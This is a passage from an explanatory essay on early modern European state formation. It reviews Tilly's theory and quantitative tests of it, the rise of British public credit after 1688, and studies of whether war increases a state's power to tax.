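It became a handicap when armies outgrew the market for mercenaries. Louis XIV had roughly 400,000 men on paper in the 1690s, equal to about a fifth of the population of the Dutch Republic. In Stuurman's summary of Tilly's argument, the city-states had capital and efficient government but too few people, while the purely coercive monarchies had people and authority but too little capital. France and Britain had all three. From the seventeenth century on, they could keep large standing forces in the field, and other states had to match them or risk defeat. Tilly thought this was why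 states that started on the other two paths eventually came to resemble the national state.

Tilly observed that powerful national states formed mostly along the edges of Europe's belt of cities, where a king could get at urban capital and the cities were too weak to stop him. A ruler could therefore win this competition because of his location, without being wiser than his rivals.

### Did Tilly claim "more war, more state"?

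Daniel Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argued on Duck of Minerva that the book cannot support the claim that the more a country fought, the more state it acquired. Many readers have taken the book to mean this because national states won out. Tilly's categories make it hard to say what "more state" would mean, since a country like the Dutch Republic could tax heavily with few officials. Tilly often regretted not calling his subject "state transformation", because people kept looking for the moment when a country became a state.

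Nexon read Tilly's account of the national state's victory as a claim about what happened in Europe, not as a general law. War could strengthen a central government in one place and break it up in another, depending on the local social classes, the weapons in use and the neighboring states. He compared this with the sociologist Norbert Elias's account of early medieval kings, who paid their horsemen in land, which gave the horsemen the means to defy the crown.

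The theory then has to predict where war will build a government and where it will weaken one. Tilly's answer depended mainly on cities, which can be measured, and on the classes that controlled them.

### A test with three centuries of tax records

In *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, Karaman and Pamuk (2013) collected the central tax revenues of 12 states between 1500 and 1799. These states held between three fifths and four fifths of Europe's population and included Poland-Lithuania, Russia and the Ottoman Empire, which earlier quantitative work had often left out. Karaman and Pamuk converted each state's revenue into silver, then divided it by population and by the daily wage of an unskilled laborer. If a government collected 50 grams of silver per person and a laborer earned 5 grams a day, its revenue was ten days' wages per person.

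In the early sixteenth century most governments collected no more than five days' wages per head. By the end of the eighteenth, the Dutch Republic collected over twenty, while England, France, Spain, Venice, Austria and Prussia collected between ten and twenty. Poland-Lithuania and the Ottoman Empire still collected less than five. Austria and Prussia were much more rural than England, so a state could raise substantial taxes without many cities.

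Karaman and Pamuk then compared revenue with three things:

- War pressure was the number of casualties per 1,000 people per year. They divided each war's casualties equally between the two coalitions, so that the measure would reflect the size of the war and not how badly a country lost it.
- Urbanization was the share of people living in towns of at least 10,000.
- A regime was representative if it had an assembly with authority over taxes, and authoritarian if it did not. As a check, they also used a measure of how often the assembly met.

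They compared each state with its own average over time, which removed the influence of permanent differences such as geography, and they allowed for changes that affected all of Europe in a given decade.

On average, one more casualty per 1,000 people was associated with about two more days' wages in revenue. Average war pressure was only 0.15 casualties per 1,000, which would add about a third of a day to average revenue of 7.3 days. Karaman and Pamuk considered their estimate a lower limit, because a fiscal invention that one war produced could spread to every country, and their method would not count this as an effect of the war. Each percentage point of urbanization was associated with between 0.3 and 0.5 more days' wages in revenue.

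Neither kind of regime raised more revenue in general, nor did either respond better to war in general. The result depended on the economy. For each additional casualty per 1,000 people, the extra revenue of a representative regime compared with an authoritarian one was

−13.18 + 164.27U

in days' wages, where U is the share of people in towns. The difference is zero when U is about 8 percent. Below that, authoritarian regimes did better in wartime, and above it, representative ones did. During the Thirty Years' War, about 2.2 percent of people under Austrian rule lived in towns and war pressure was about 0.4. By this formula, an authoritarian Austria would have raised about four more days' wages per head than it would have with its actual representative regime.

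Karaman and Pamuk argued that landlords resisted a central government because they depended on their own armed power to control land and labor, and that an assembly helped them resist. Merchants had less use for private force and more to gain from a government that could fight for trade. An assembly helped merchants agree on taxes and supervise how the government spent the money.

Their coefficients allow a closer look at this explanation. In the first version of their model, an additional casualty per 1,000 people had roughly these effects on revenue, in days' wages per head:

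| Share of people in towns | Authoritarian regime | Representative regime |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +12 | +2 |
| 8% | +2 | +2 |
| 15% | −9 | +2 |

Representative regimes gained about the same from war in rural and urban countries. Almost the whole pattern comes from authoritarian regimes, which did very well in rural countries and badly in urban ones. When Karaman and Pamuk measured how often assemblies met, representative regimes did improve with urbanization in most versions of the model, but authoritarian regimes worsened by much more. This is better evidence that kings found townspeople hard to coerce than that assemblies became more useful as towns grew.

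The authoritarian result also rests on few countries. Only three authoritarian regimes were above the 8 percent threshold (the Ottoman Empire, Spain after 1650 and France after 1680), and all three had other troubles. The exact threshold matters less, since it ranged from 7.3 to 11.5 percent across versions of the model. In the main version, at values between about 5 and 11 percent, the two types of regime did not differ significantly.

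These figures may also overstate the effect of assemblies, because a king might call one only when he expected it to agree to taxes. Karaman and Pamuk repeated their analysis using each state's regime or level of urbanization 50 or 100 years earlier, which current tax disputes could not have affected, and found the same pattern. This helps, but an old assembly might also reflect a slowly changing local custom that affected taxes in another way. Karaman and Pamuk had better grounds for treating war as a cause, since its timing often depended on dynastic accidents and diplomatic blunders.

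Much of the growth in revenue had other sources. After accounting for war, towns and regime in each country, Karaman and Pamuk estimated that revenue across Europe was still one to three days higher in 1700 than in the early sixteenth century, and four to six days higher by 1800. The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis, whose work Nexon cited, doubts that rulers' ability to raise revenue increased much in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The estimates partly support her view, because most of this common increase came in the eighteenth century. The increase may reflect military and fiscal methods that countries copied from one another, which would support Tilly's account, or the growth of commerce, which may have had little to do with war.

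The study also tested only part of Tilly's theory. Revenue per head does not measure the kind of organization a ruler built, which Tilly predicted would be bulky in rural regions and lean in commercial ones. The political scientist Thomas Ertman, whom Stuurman cited on this point, argued that a highly developed market economy needs a larger and more sophisticated tax service. If he is right, commerce could make taxes more productive without making the tax service smaller.

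### Did Tilly sort the cases after the fact?

A historian who already knows how France, Venice and Russia turned out could easily invent a category for each. Karaman and Pamuk's figures on towns reduce this risk somewhat, because they were collected for other purposes. Prussia, Russia, Sweden, Austria and Poland-Lithuania were always below Karaman and Pamuk's thresholds, Venice and the Dutch Republic were always above them, and England, France and Spain came close at some point. These groups roughly match Tilly's.

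The fit is worse for Portugal and the Ottoman Empire, which were also near the threshold. Karaman and Pamuk reported that Tilly put Portugal on the capital-intensive path with Venice, but the massive state Portugal built up over the spice trade hardly fits that path. The Ottoman Empire had enough towns to resemble France by this measure, yet it remained an empire that collected tribute through regional powerholders.

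Prussia is more troublesome for Tilly because it seems to belong to two groups. It was a rural, coercion-intensive country, but Stuurman noted that Tilly also listed it with Britain, France and Spain among the states that profited from being near the belt of cities. Prussia did change by acquiring richer provinces in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But if a state moves into the successful group once it has succeeded, its membership in that group does not explain its success. Someone applying the typology would have to say beforehand how many towns, or how much trade, a country needed to qualify.

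Even a firm rule would leave out differences within each group. England and France both followed the path of capitalized coercion, but England's rulers bargained with an assembly of the wealthy, while France's made private deals with financiers. Nexon mentioned one possible reason unrelated to capital, which is that England had inherited a working kingdom from before the Norman Conquest of 1066. This advantage helped push Philip Augustus of France into reforms of his own.

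Stuurman proposed two readings of Tilly's theory, one strong and one weak. In the strong form, the demands of war and the balance of capital and coercion are enough to explain the main differences between European states. In the weak form, they are necessary but not sufficient. Stuurman defended only the weak form, and the history of Poland and Prussia supports his view.

### Poland and Prussia

In 1600, Brandenburg, Prussia and Poland were all rural, with noble landlords who controlled their peasants' labor and sat in assemblies that could refuse taxes. The Duchy of Prussia was a fief of the Polish crown until 1657. Poland had to fight wars, since both Russia and Sweden invaded it in the 1650s. Yet Prussia became a great power, and in the late eighteenth century it joined Russia and Austria in dividing up Poland.

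The rulers of Brandenburg and Poland made very different bargains with their nobles. In 1653 Frederick William, the Elector of Brandenburg, got six years of taxes from the nobles by confirming their privileges and their power over their peasants. When a new war began two years later, he used his army to collect more without their consent. In Poland the nobles elected the king, and from 1652 a single deputy could break up a session of the parliament and cancel everything it had passed. The king could neither buy off the whole nobility nor overpower it.

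Karaman and Pamuk criticized Tilly for not explaining why Prussia and Russia succeeded while Poland and Hungary failed. In an earlier working paper with the same title, they grouped Poland-Lithuania and Hungary as rural countries with representative regimes that collapsed under the pressure of war. Their data on Prussia fit this explanation, because its revenue improved after an authoritarian regime replaced a representative one in about 1650.

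The criticism is not entirely fair, because Tilly did discuss the Polish and Hungarian nobles. He treated them as the extreme of the coercion-intensive path, where armed landlords were so powerful that none could permanently control the others. In his terms, Poland had accumulated plenty of coercion but had not concentrated it. That describes the difference accurately but does not explain why Frederick William could concentrate coercion and the Polish kings could not.

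Karaman and Pamuk's answer leaves a similar gap, since they showed that it mattered whether a rural country had a strong assembly, but not why Prussia's nobles lost theirs while Poland's kept it. Ertman looked for the answer in the order in which assemblies were established, serious military pressure began and universities spread, and in chance factors such as foreign invasions and capable rulers. His approach can account for the influence of a talented elector, but it loses some of the generality that made Tilly's theory attractive.

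### Cooperation and force

Martoccio thought Tilly had exaggerated how much rulers could coerce anyone, and he saw cooperation, rather than capital, as the opposite of coercion. He argued that between about 1350 and 1650, independent mercenary companies fought better than royal governments did, and most rulers' main problem was getting other people to cooperate. Rulers hired companies they did not fully control, joined leagues with other towns and signed treaties of submission with weaker neighbors.

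Florence ruled hundreds of small communities outright and had partial authority over several formerly independent cities. It also represented minor lords, contracted with mercenary companies and belonged to protective leagues, while remaining a legal subject of the Holy Roman Emperor. Its government rested on a large number of separate agreements, many with terms for leaving or renegotiating them. New lords took care to copy their predecessors' agreements. Martoccio concluded that places like Florence were normal in early modern Europe, and that England, France and Prussia were the exceptions.

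A reader of his post replied that Tilly's capital-intensive path already involves a lot of cooperation. Rulers bargained where organized groups had ready money, and used force where wealth was scattered among peasants who were hard to negotiate with.

Martoccio's objection still weakens the racketeering comparison for this part of Europe. A town that joined a league to keep out mercenaries was buying protection from partners who often had not created the danger, and it had some say over the terms. Tilly's theory is better at explaining why such arrangements became inadequate once kings could send very large armies against them. But these bargains often combined agreement with force. A small city might have negotiated every clause of its treaty of submission to Florence and still have signed because it feared what Florence, or someone worse, would do if it refused.

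## Britain's public credit and its power to make war

Of the states that combined coercion with capital, Britain did the most to make up for a small population. France had about 20 million people in 1700, roughly three times as many as Great Britain. The two countries fought seven major wars between 1689 and 1815, and Britain clearly lost only the one over American independence. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer called Britain a "fiscal-military state", meaning one whose main business was taxing and borrowing on a large scale to pay for war. *The Fiscal-Military State*, an essay in an economics newsletter, explains that the "sinews" in Brewer's title are the taxes, public debt and administration that connected the state to its military power.

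The naval historian Nicholas Rodger objected that a general model of this kind does not capture the British case, in which the navy mattered most. If anything, the navy's importance made money matter more, because an army abroad could live partly by plunder, but a fleet needed dockyards, timber and wages year after year.

### How the government raised the money

England was lightly taxed before 1688. O'Brien (2005) estimates in *Fiscal and Financial Preconditions for the Rise of British Naval Hegemony 1485-1815* that the government's revenue was then 2 to 3 percent of national income in peacetime and 5 to 6 percent in wartime. After the 1690s it took 8 to 10 percent in peacetime and more in wartime. Economic growth accounts for only a small part of the increase in revenue. O'Brien (2001) points out in *Fiscal Exceptionalism* that national output roughly tripled between 1688 and 1815, while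 tax receipts rose about fifteenfold.

Brewer calculated that between 75 and 85 percent of government spending in the century after 1688 went to the armed forces and to interest on debts from earlier wars. Spending rose from £3.2 million in 1700, a year of peace, to £9.8 million in 1710, during the War of the Spanish Succession.

The kings whom Parliament later accused of arbitrary government had already improved the way England collected taxes. Charles II at first leased the collection of customs (taxes on trade) and excise (a tax on goods such as beer and salt) to private syndicates known as tax farmers. A syndicate paid the king a fixed rent, kept whatever it collected above that, and lent him money on the security of the taxes. But the farmers asked for lower rent when trade was poor, as it often was during a war. In 1670 the customs farmers demanded a promise of lower rent if England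 fought the Dutch again. The king's ministers refused to let financiers question royal policy, canceled the lease and set up a customs service of their own. They took over the excise twelve years later. By then the Treasury had spent decades supervising the farmers, and it hired many of their staff.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with his daughter Mary and her Dutch husband, William of Orange. From then on the Crown could not impose new taxes without Parliament's consent, and Parliament also gained the right to audit government spending. When Parliament approved a new long-term loan, it usually created a tax and pledged the revenue to pay the interest, so the king could no longer decide each year whether to pay his lenders or spend the money on something else. In 1728, for example, duties on coal backed a loan of £1.75 million. Several of the pledged taxes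 brought in too little, so in 1698 the government set up a separate fund to cover the shortfalls.

By 1694 the government had used up its first large loan and needed another. It offered 8 percent on £1.2 million and let the lenders form a company, the Bank of England, with the right to issue banknotes. Investors took up the whole loan in less than two weeks. The Bank managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. More and more of the government's income passed through the Bank, so a government that stopped paying its creditors risked losing access to its own money.

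Long-term debt that investors could trade made borrowing for war easier to sustain. A king who borrows £1 million for a year has to find £1 million the next year, perhaps during the same war. A government that raises the same sum by selling bonds with no repayment date at 5 percent has to find only £50,000 a year in interest, and a bondholder who wants his money back can sell to someone else. The national debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. Shortly after Waterloo it was 2.7 times national income.

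### The same loan at different rates

The easiest way to see the value of good credit is to calculate what the Bank's original loan of £1.2 million would have cost at the rates the government paid on later loans.

| Year | Rate | Annual interest on £1.2 million | Loan that £96,000 a year could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1694 (war) | 8% | £96,000 | £1.2 million |
| 1707 (war) | 6.25% | £75,000 | £1.5 million |
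| 1721 (peace) | 5% | £60,000 | £1.9 million |
| 1731 (peace) | 3% | £36,000 | £3.2 million |

A tax that supported one such loan in 1694 could have supported nearly three in 1731. But governments usually pay higher interest during wars, when they need to borrow a great deal and might be defeated. Between the two war years, the annual cost fell by only about a fifth. The rates come from a list of loans in *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989). The list starts with two loans at 14 percent, and including them would make the fall look even larger. But one consisted mainly of annuities that ended when the holder died and the other was a lottery, so the payments included some of the lenders' own capital.

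### Why anyone would lend to a king

No court could make a king repay a loan or stop him from confiscating property. James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London in 1617, at 10 percent for one year. When the year ended, he paid the interest, kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 percent on its own authority, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

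A king has some reason to repay, since he may want to borrow again. North and Weingast argued that this reason fails when lenders most need it. Suppose a king can save 100 by defaulting but would lose access to future loans worth 10 a year to him. If he has a 5 percent chance of losing his throne each year, the future loans are worth 200 in total, by the same calculation as for Olson's bandit and the mill, so he repays. If a war raises the chance to 20 percent, the loans are worth only 50, and he defaults.

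A ruler with a second source of money can also treat his existing lenders as disposable. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, because Italian merchants had begun to operate there on a larger scale and he could turn to them for loans instead.

North and Weingast thought the settlement of 1688 solved the problem by giving wealth holders a veto. In their view, this made the king's promise to repay a credible commitment, one he would still have reason to keep when the time came. After 1688 the king could not change the terms of a loan without Parliament or dismiss judges who ruled against him. He also knew that Parliament's supporters had removed two kings in forty years. In return, Parliament gave William enough tax revenue for a major war against France, so he had less need to confiscate property.

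North and Weingast had to explain why Parliament, whose motives were no nobler than the king's, did not start confiscating property itself. They argued that several bodies now had to agree. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could authorize it, and independent courts protected private property. Parliament had also abolished the royal courts that enforced the king's orders, and neither side was allowed to rebuild them. On North and Weingast's account, the ruler's promises also became credible partly because he had been too weak to refuse to make them. Charles I had no standing army, unlike the kings of France and Spain, and they thought the opposition to him would probably have failed if he had had one.

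Their main evidence is the sudden growth of borrowing. Just before the revolution, the Crown could borrow only small sums for short periods, at 6 to 30 percent interest, while Holland was borrowing £5 million long-term at 4 percent. Nine years later England's debt was about 40 percent of national income, more than people would have lent voluntarily if they had expected a default.

### How much of this was due to the constitution?

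O'Brien thought this account began too late. The excise dated from the Civil War of the 1640s, and the Stuarts had ended tax farming before James II fled. Their debt was small, and interest on it may have taken as little as 15 percent of revenue. Charles II suspended payment on over £1 million of debt in 1672, but O'Brien considered this too minor to have frightened later investors. He argued that England could borrow heavily after 1688 largely because its earlier taxes and debts had been so low.

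Low debt would reassure lenders, but it does not explain why the Crown had paid such high interest on the little it borrowed. According to Sussman's *Financial Developments in London*, financial changes in the seventeenth century had helped lower the cost of capital in London, and the city's government could borrow at about 4 percent by 1680. The Crown's higher rates therefore seem to reflect distrust of the Crown in particular, which supports North and Weingast.

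Interest rates after 1688 are harder for them to explain. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates rose and fell with Dutch ones, so some of the later decline must have had causes common to both countries. Britain also paid no less interest than European states that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh's earlier working paper, *Constitutions and Commitment*, reported that Britain's risk premium, the extra interest lenders charge for the danger of default, even rose in the decades after the revolution.

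These findings refute the idea that investors immediately rewarded the new constitution with low interest rates. They are weaker evidence against the argument that it let the government borrow more. Lenders normally demand higher interest as a debt grows, so a borrower who pays 8 percent on £17 million has better credit than one who pays 8 percent on £1 million. Sussman and Yafeh also found that Britain owed less per person than Holland until about 1780, so Britain's borrowing was remarkable mainly compared with its own past.

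Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, raised a different objection. North and Weingast said that Parliament represented wealth holders, but most of its members owned land, not government bonds. Landowners paid the land tax that helped service the debt and could cut their own taxes if the government defaulted, so giving them a veto would not obviously reassure bondholders.

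Adding vetoes could even make default more likely. Suppose the government owes 100 in interest and the pledged taxes bring in only 80. If the Crown, the Lords and the Commons must all approve a new tax to cover the other 20, any one of them can cause a default by doing nothing. Stasavage thought the Bank of England changed this. If the Bank could withhold the government's revenue after a default, doing nothing would hurt the government too, and creditors would need allies in only one of the three bodies to block any attempt to remove the Bank's powers.

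Financiers found allies in the Whig party. They held only 10 to 15 percent of the seats in the House of Commons, but they belonged to a coalition with Whig landowners who needed their votes on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne. Party leaders met often, influenced the choice of candidates and could punish members who broke ranks. When the Whigs controlled the Commons between 1708 and 1710, they voted to raise the tax on income from land, although most of them were landowners.

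The Tories, who opposed both the large debt and the land tax, took over the government in 1710. Between July and early November, the price of Bank of England stock fell by 20 percent, and the government had to pay more for its loans. England had all its new constitutional protections by 1711, but they did not stop the government from forcing holders of short-term navy debt to exchange it that year for shares in a new company, the South Sea Company. The economic historian Duncan Needham puts the amount that the company could convert at just over £9 million.

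Stasavage also compared interest rates on government loans between 1690 and 1730 with the party in control of each house. A change from complete Tory to complete Whig control was associated with a fall in rates of about 2 percentage points, after allowing for the amount borrowed, inflation, lottery prizes and a general trend. He had few loans to work with, and the Whigs' return to power in 1714 and 1715 came soon after a peace, which would have lowered rates anyway. A shift from peace to war cannot explain why rates rose in 1710, however, because England had been at war since 1702. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage, 2007) dates the consolidation of Britain's credit to 1715, when a long period of Whig rule began.

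His argument also implies that an assembly with real power in France might have voted against the state's creditors, because they had little representation in French assemblies. In 1715 one proposal for limited government there was meant to make it easier to repudiate the debt that Louis XIV had left. *Paying for War and Building States* extends this idea to taxation. It examines countries from each of Tilly's three paths and finds that their institutions developed according to whether the people in the ruling coalition were creditors of the state or debtors, not according to the balance of capital and coercion.

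This corrects Tilly's account of the middle path more than it refutes it. A ruler needed capitalists to bargain with, but those lenders also needed political allies who would vote for repayment even when default was cheaper.

### Budgets and victory

Britain is only one country, and its success had other possible causes, including the sea around it. Cox and Dincecco, in *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess*, looked for the same pattern in ten European polities over more than 250 years, ending with the First World War. They recorded when each one adopted a "credible budget", meaning one that was set by statute, expired after a fixed term, usually a year, and was open to audit by parliament. Before this reform, any state budget was the ruler's private plan.

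They argued that parliaments approve more taxes if they can check where the money goes, and that investors lend more if they expect repayment. A state with more money in wartime should then win more often, because the outcome of early modern wars depended on who could keep paying longest.

A credible budget was associated with a 36 to 44 percent increase in wartime spending per person, relative to peacetime. Excluding draws, coalitions with credible budgets won 79 percent of their wars against opponents without them. The figure was 73 percent for wars fought within Europe, so easy victories over poorer opponents overseas explain little of the advantage. Cox and Dincecco also estimated that, after accounting for each side's soldiers and weapons, gaining a budgetary advantage would raise a coalition's chance of winning from 50 percent to nearly 80 percent.

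The spending result held after Cox and Dincecco allowed for economic development, civil wars, the quality of monarchs, the economic strength of opponents and the extent of voting rights, and it did not depend on England or any other single country. The figures for victories are harder to interpret. A government that must explain its spending to a parliament may avoid wars it is likely to lose, and so win a larger share of its wars without fighting any better. Cox and Dincecco thought that democratic governments had become more careful about which wars they joined.

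Extending the vote made no detectable difference to spending or to victory in war. A ruler gained strength by submitting to people who could refuse him money, whether or not they represented anyone else. But this may depend on local history, because many European parliaments had long had the right to refuse taxes. Cox and Dincecco warned that budgets might do less to strengthen states whose legislatures had no such power.

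### Whom the state protected and who paid

The British case suggests that a racketeer who needs other people's money does better when they can restrain him. A king whose lenders could hold him to his promises could borrow far more than he could seize. William III accepted limits on his power at home, which let him borrow enough to fight a larger war abroad.

The restraint mainly protected people with money to lend. According to Needham, the Bank, the East India Company and the South Sea Company held nearly half of the national debt by 1714. The government had to keep their confidence, while most of the people whose taxes paid the interest had no vote. In Lane's and Tilly's terms, control of the protector had shifted from the monarch toward a dominant class. Some of the interest compensated lenders for supplying money and taking a risk, so it was not all tribute. But to keep its promise to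 bondholders, the government had to collect the tax even in a bad year.

Landowners limited their own share of taxation. Memories of the Civil War, which O'Brien thought had begun as a tax revolt, made it dangerous for any government to investigate private incomes. The land tax used fixed local quotas that hardly changed between 1694 and 1798, and local notables controlled its assessment. The government therefore taxed goods, and customs, excise and other indirect taxes raised about three quarters of tax revenue in the century after 1713. Epoch Magazine, a history magazine, puts the excise alone at more than half of all government income by 1770, and lists beer, malt, tea, soap, candles and salt among the taxed goods. Poor households had to buy many of these goods and spent a larger part of their income on them than rich ones did. Britain introduced an income tax only in 1799, during the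 war against revolutionary France.

British workers may have paid more for protection than French ones. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016) cites the sociologist Samuel Clark's estimate that in 1790 a London worker had to work 18 days to pay his share of state taxes, while a Paris worker had to work 14. The estimate covers only one year and two cities, and it leaves out what people owed to landlords and the Church. Still, if limits on the Crown had mainly helped ordinary taxpayers, one would expect the London worker to have owed less than the Paris worker. Ordinary taxpayers gained their own rights later and by other means.

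Limits on the Crown also did not make the government less likely to create the dangers it protected people from. By reassuring lenders, the settlement helped pay for William's war with France, which he had wanted England to join before he became its king. Louis XIV sheltered James II and sent troops to help him recover the throne, so the threat to England was real by 1689. It is as hard to establish how much of the later fighting Britain could have avoided as it was in the case of Francis I and Milan, but the British government could now afford to fight far more.

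## Does war increase a state's power to tax?

Britain collected far more tax after a century of wars with France than before it, as Tilly's account predicts. But a government that can tax and borrow more can also fight more, so the same pattern would appear if Britain's finances had caused its wars. The question is whether fighting more leaves a country better able to raise revenue than it would have been if it had fought less. Economists call this ability fiscal capacity and usually measure it by tax revenue, either per head or as a share of national income.

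### Why the effect is hard to measure

Rich rulers may go to war more often. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, pointed out that military strength influences a ruler's decision to fight, so a strong state may be a cause of war. Dincecco and Prado (2012), in *Warfare, Fiscal Capacity, and Performance*, thought this problem was small. They relied on historians who found that early modern kings fought for glory and to defend their lands whether or not they could afford it, partly because they did not lose their thrones when they were defeated. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a king who starts wars regardless of his means can still fight for longer if he is rich.

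Conquest creates a different problem, because it can remove the states that collect the least from the comparison. Suppose four states collect 2, 4, 6 and 8 per head, an average of 5. The two that collect the most conquer the other two and keep taxing their original subjects at the same rates. Someone who later studies the surviving states will find an average of 7 and may conclude that war raised taxes, although no ruler has become better at collecting them.

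Wars also coincided with other changes that could have raised revenue. After the Black Death of the fourteenth century, surviving Europeans had higher incomes, which gave rulers more to tax and more to spend on war. Gennaioli and Voth accepted that this played a part but noted that revenue grew much faster than incomes. Governments can also grow in fairly peaceful times. The great powers were at war in 78 percent of years in the eighteenth century and only 40 percent in the nineteenth. Yet Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, report that French public spending rose by 444 percent between 1815 and 1913.

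Researchers cannot assign wars to countries at random, so they look for differences that a country did not choose, such as wars among its neighbors or the luck that decides a close campaign.

### Why taxes may stay high after a war

A war increases taxes permanently only if they stay above their prewar level after it ends. This lasting increase is called the ratchet effect, or Peacock and Wiseman's displacement effect. Suppose a government collects 100 a year before a war and 160 during it. Afterward it owes 20 a year in interest on its war debt and spends 10 a year on officials and soldiers it has decided to keep. It therefore keeps collecting 130 a year, and taxes are at that level when the next war begins.

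Even then, the war may account for much less than the extra 30. If growing trade would have raised revenue by 2 percent a year anyway, the government would have been collecting about 122 after ten years of peace, and the war added only about 8.

Taxes also persist for reasons besides debt. Dincecco and Prado explained that national taxes were hard for a ruler to establish because nobles, clergy and privileged towns resisted them. A successor who inherits the system has little reason to give it up. The Italian rulers who regained their thrones after 1815 returned some old rights to local elites but kept Napoleon's tax reforms.

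States sometimes give up wartime taxes after the war. Britain introduced an income tax in 1799, repealed it in 1802, and brought it back in 1803 when war with France resumed. Parliament abolished it again in 1816 and did not bring it back until 1842. The United States let its Civil War income tax lapse in 1872 but kept the bureau that had collected it. A country can therefore keep some of its ability to tax after it stops collecting a tax, so revenue alone is an incomplete measure of that ability.

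### Past wars and present taxes

*The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson 2009) offers one reason why the threat of war might lead a government to invest in tax collection. Suppose two groups compete for power. The group in office hesitates to build an efficient tax service because its rivals may take over and use the service to enrich themselves by taxing its members. But if the country needs an army, whichever group is in office will spend the money on defense, which protects both groups, so building the tax service is less risky.

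They compared 103 countries by the share of years each had spent in external wars between 1816, or independence if that came later, and 1975. A country whose share was 10 percentage points higher than another's scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher, on a scale from zero to one, for taxes as a share of national income. The result was about the same for income taxes alone. In both comparisons, they controlled for the country's history of democracy and the origins of its legal system. But a gap of 10 points is unusually large, since the average country was at war in only 3 percent of years.

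Besley and Persson did not claim that war caused the difference. They warned that conquered states were missing from their data and that strong states might have fought more. The relationship was also weaker when they compared countries only within regions, so much of it reflects the contrast between Western Europe and regions such as Africa, which differ in many ways besides their wars.

Dincecco and Prado measured war by casualties instead of years, because bigger wars need more money. For each of 96 countries, they added up military casualties in 141 wars between 1816 and 1913 and divided the total by the country's present area. They compared this figure with the share of the country's tax revenue in the 1990s that came from direct taxes, such as those on income and property. Weak governments tend to rely on customs duties, which are easier to collect, so a high share of direct taxes suggests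 a capable tax service. The share was 22 percentage points higher in the top tenth of countries by casualties than in countries with none.

Their data account for vanished states better than most datasets do. For example, they counted the Zulu Kingdom's losses as South Africa's and divided the Austrian Empire's losses among the modern countries on its territory. This division is somewhat arbitrary, since it gives Slovenia a share of the losses from wars that the government in Vienna raised taxes to fight, but the main results did not change when they assigned all the losses to Austria.

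A more serious weakness is that the relationship depends partly on rich countries. When Dincecco and Prado left out members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. If war had no effect, a relationship at least that strong would still appear by chance about 13 percent of the time. It became significant again when they adjusted for colonial history instead of continent, so the result outside the OECD depends on which other factors they adjusted for.

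### Why a threat of war can discourage taxation

Medieval Europeans fought constantly, yet most of their rulers collected very little tax. Gennaioli and Voth explained this with a model of two neighboring rulers. At first, local lords keep all the taxes in both countries. A ruler can take over a district by crushing its lord or buying him off, and he starts with the districts that resist least. Taking over enough districts to collect R in each of two periods costs him cR², where c is higher in a more divided country because its lords resist more.

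In peacetime, a ruler with annual revenue R gains 2R − cR², which is greatest when R is 1/c. War makes revenue less attractive because a ruler spends everything he collects in the first period on fighting, and the winner takes both countries' revenue in the second. A unit of annual revenue is worth 2 to a ruler at peace but only a half at war with even odds, because he has an even chance of losing the second period's revenue.

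But revenue also improves his chance of winning. If θ is the probability of war and λ is how much each extra unit of revenue raises his chance of victory, his best choice is

R = (1 − 3θ/4) / (c − λθ)

This is higher than his peacetime revenue only if λ is greater than 3c/4. A threat of war therefore strengthens the tax system only where money matters enough in war, and money has to matter more in a divided country, where c is higher.

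In the table's example, the chance of war is 40 percent, and c is 1 in the united country and 1.25 in the divided one. Revenue is given as a percentage of what the united country would collect in peacetime.

| Situation | United country | Divided country |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of war | 100 | 80 |
| Money matters little (λ = 0.5) | 88 | 67 |
| Money matters more (λ = 0.85) | 106 | 77 |
| Money matters a great deal (λ = 1) | 117 | 82 |

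When money matters little to winning wars, the rulers of both the united and the divided country collect less than they would in peacetime, because even a poor neighbor has a good chance of seizing whatever they build. As money becomes more important, the united country's ruler starts to collect more than in peacetime, while the divided country's ruler still collects less. For each extra unit of revenue, the latter would have to overcome increasingly hostile lords, and the better chance of victory is not worth the effort. He collects more than in peacetime only when money matters a great deal, and by then he is further behind the other ruler than he was in peacetime.

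Gennaioli and Voth also considered a divided country that gets less military strength for its money, perhaps because its army is smaller. If this disadvantage is large enough, its ruler collects less and less revenue as money becomes more important in war. His neighbor is raising more revenue to conquer him, so he is increasingly likely to lose whatever he builds. He rationally drops out of the competition, even though this makes his defeat more likely.

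The importance of money in war also affects which ruler attacks. When money matters little, the poorer ruler attacks because he has a reasonable chance of capturing a richer country, whereas the richer ruler attacks when it matters a great deal. Wars can therefore be just as frequent in both cases, but they tend to build large states only when money matters a great deal.

### What 374 battles can tell us

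Gennaioli and Voth argued that changes in warfare after 1500 made money more important in Europe. New fortresses were expensive, and they made wars longer because an army that had won a battle still had to besiege them. Soldiers with firearms also needed regular training, so rulers began to keep them on the payroll between wars.

To test this, they collected 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800 and compared the revenues of the two sides. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time. After 1650 it won more often than it lost, and the bigger its advantage, the more often it won. Over the whole period, raising the richer side's advantage by one standard deviation increased its chance of victory from 54.5 to 62.8 percent.

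The evidence that money became more important around 1650 is thin. The main analysis used 257 battles, but a comparable analysis of the years before 1650 had only 38. The estimated effect of revenue was 0.45 before 1650 and 0.62 afterward. The earlier estimate is not statistically significant. Gennaioli and Voth called the later one highly significant, but it is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Both estimates are so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance. Battles may also be a poor measure, since Gennaioli and Voth themselves say that sieges had become more important.

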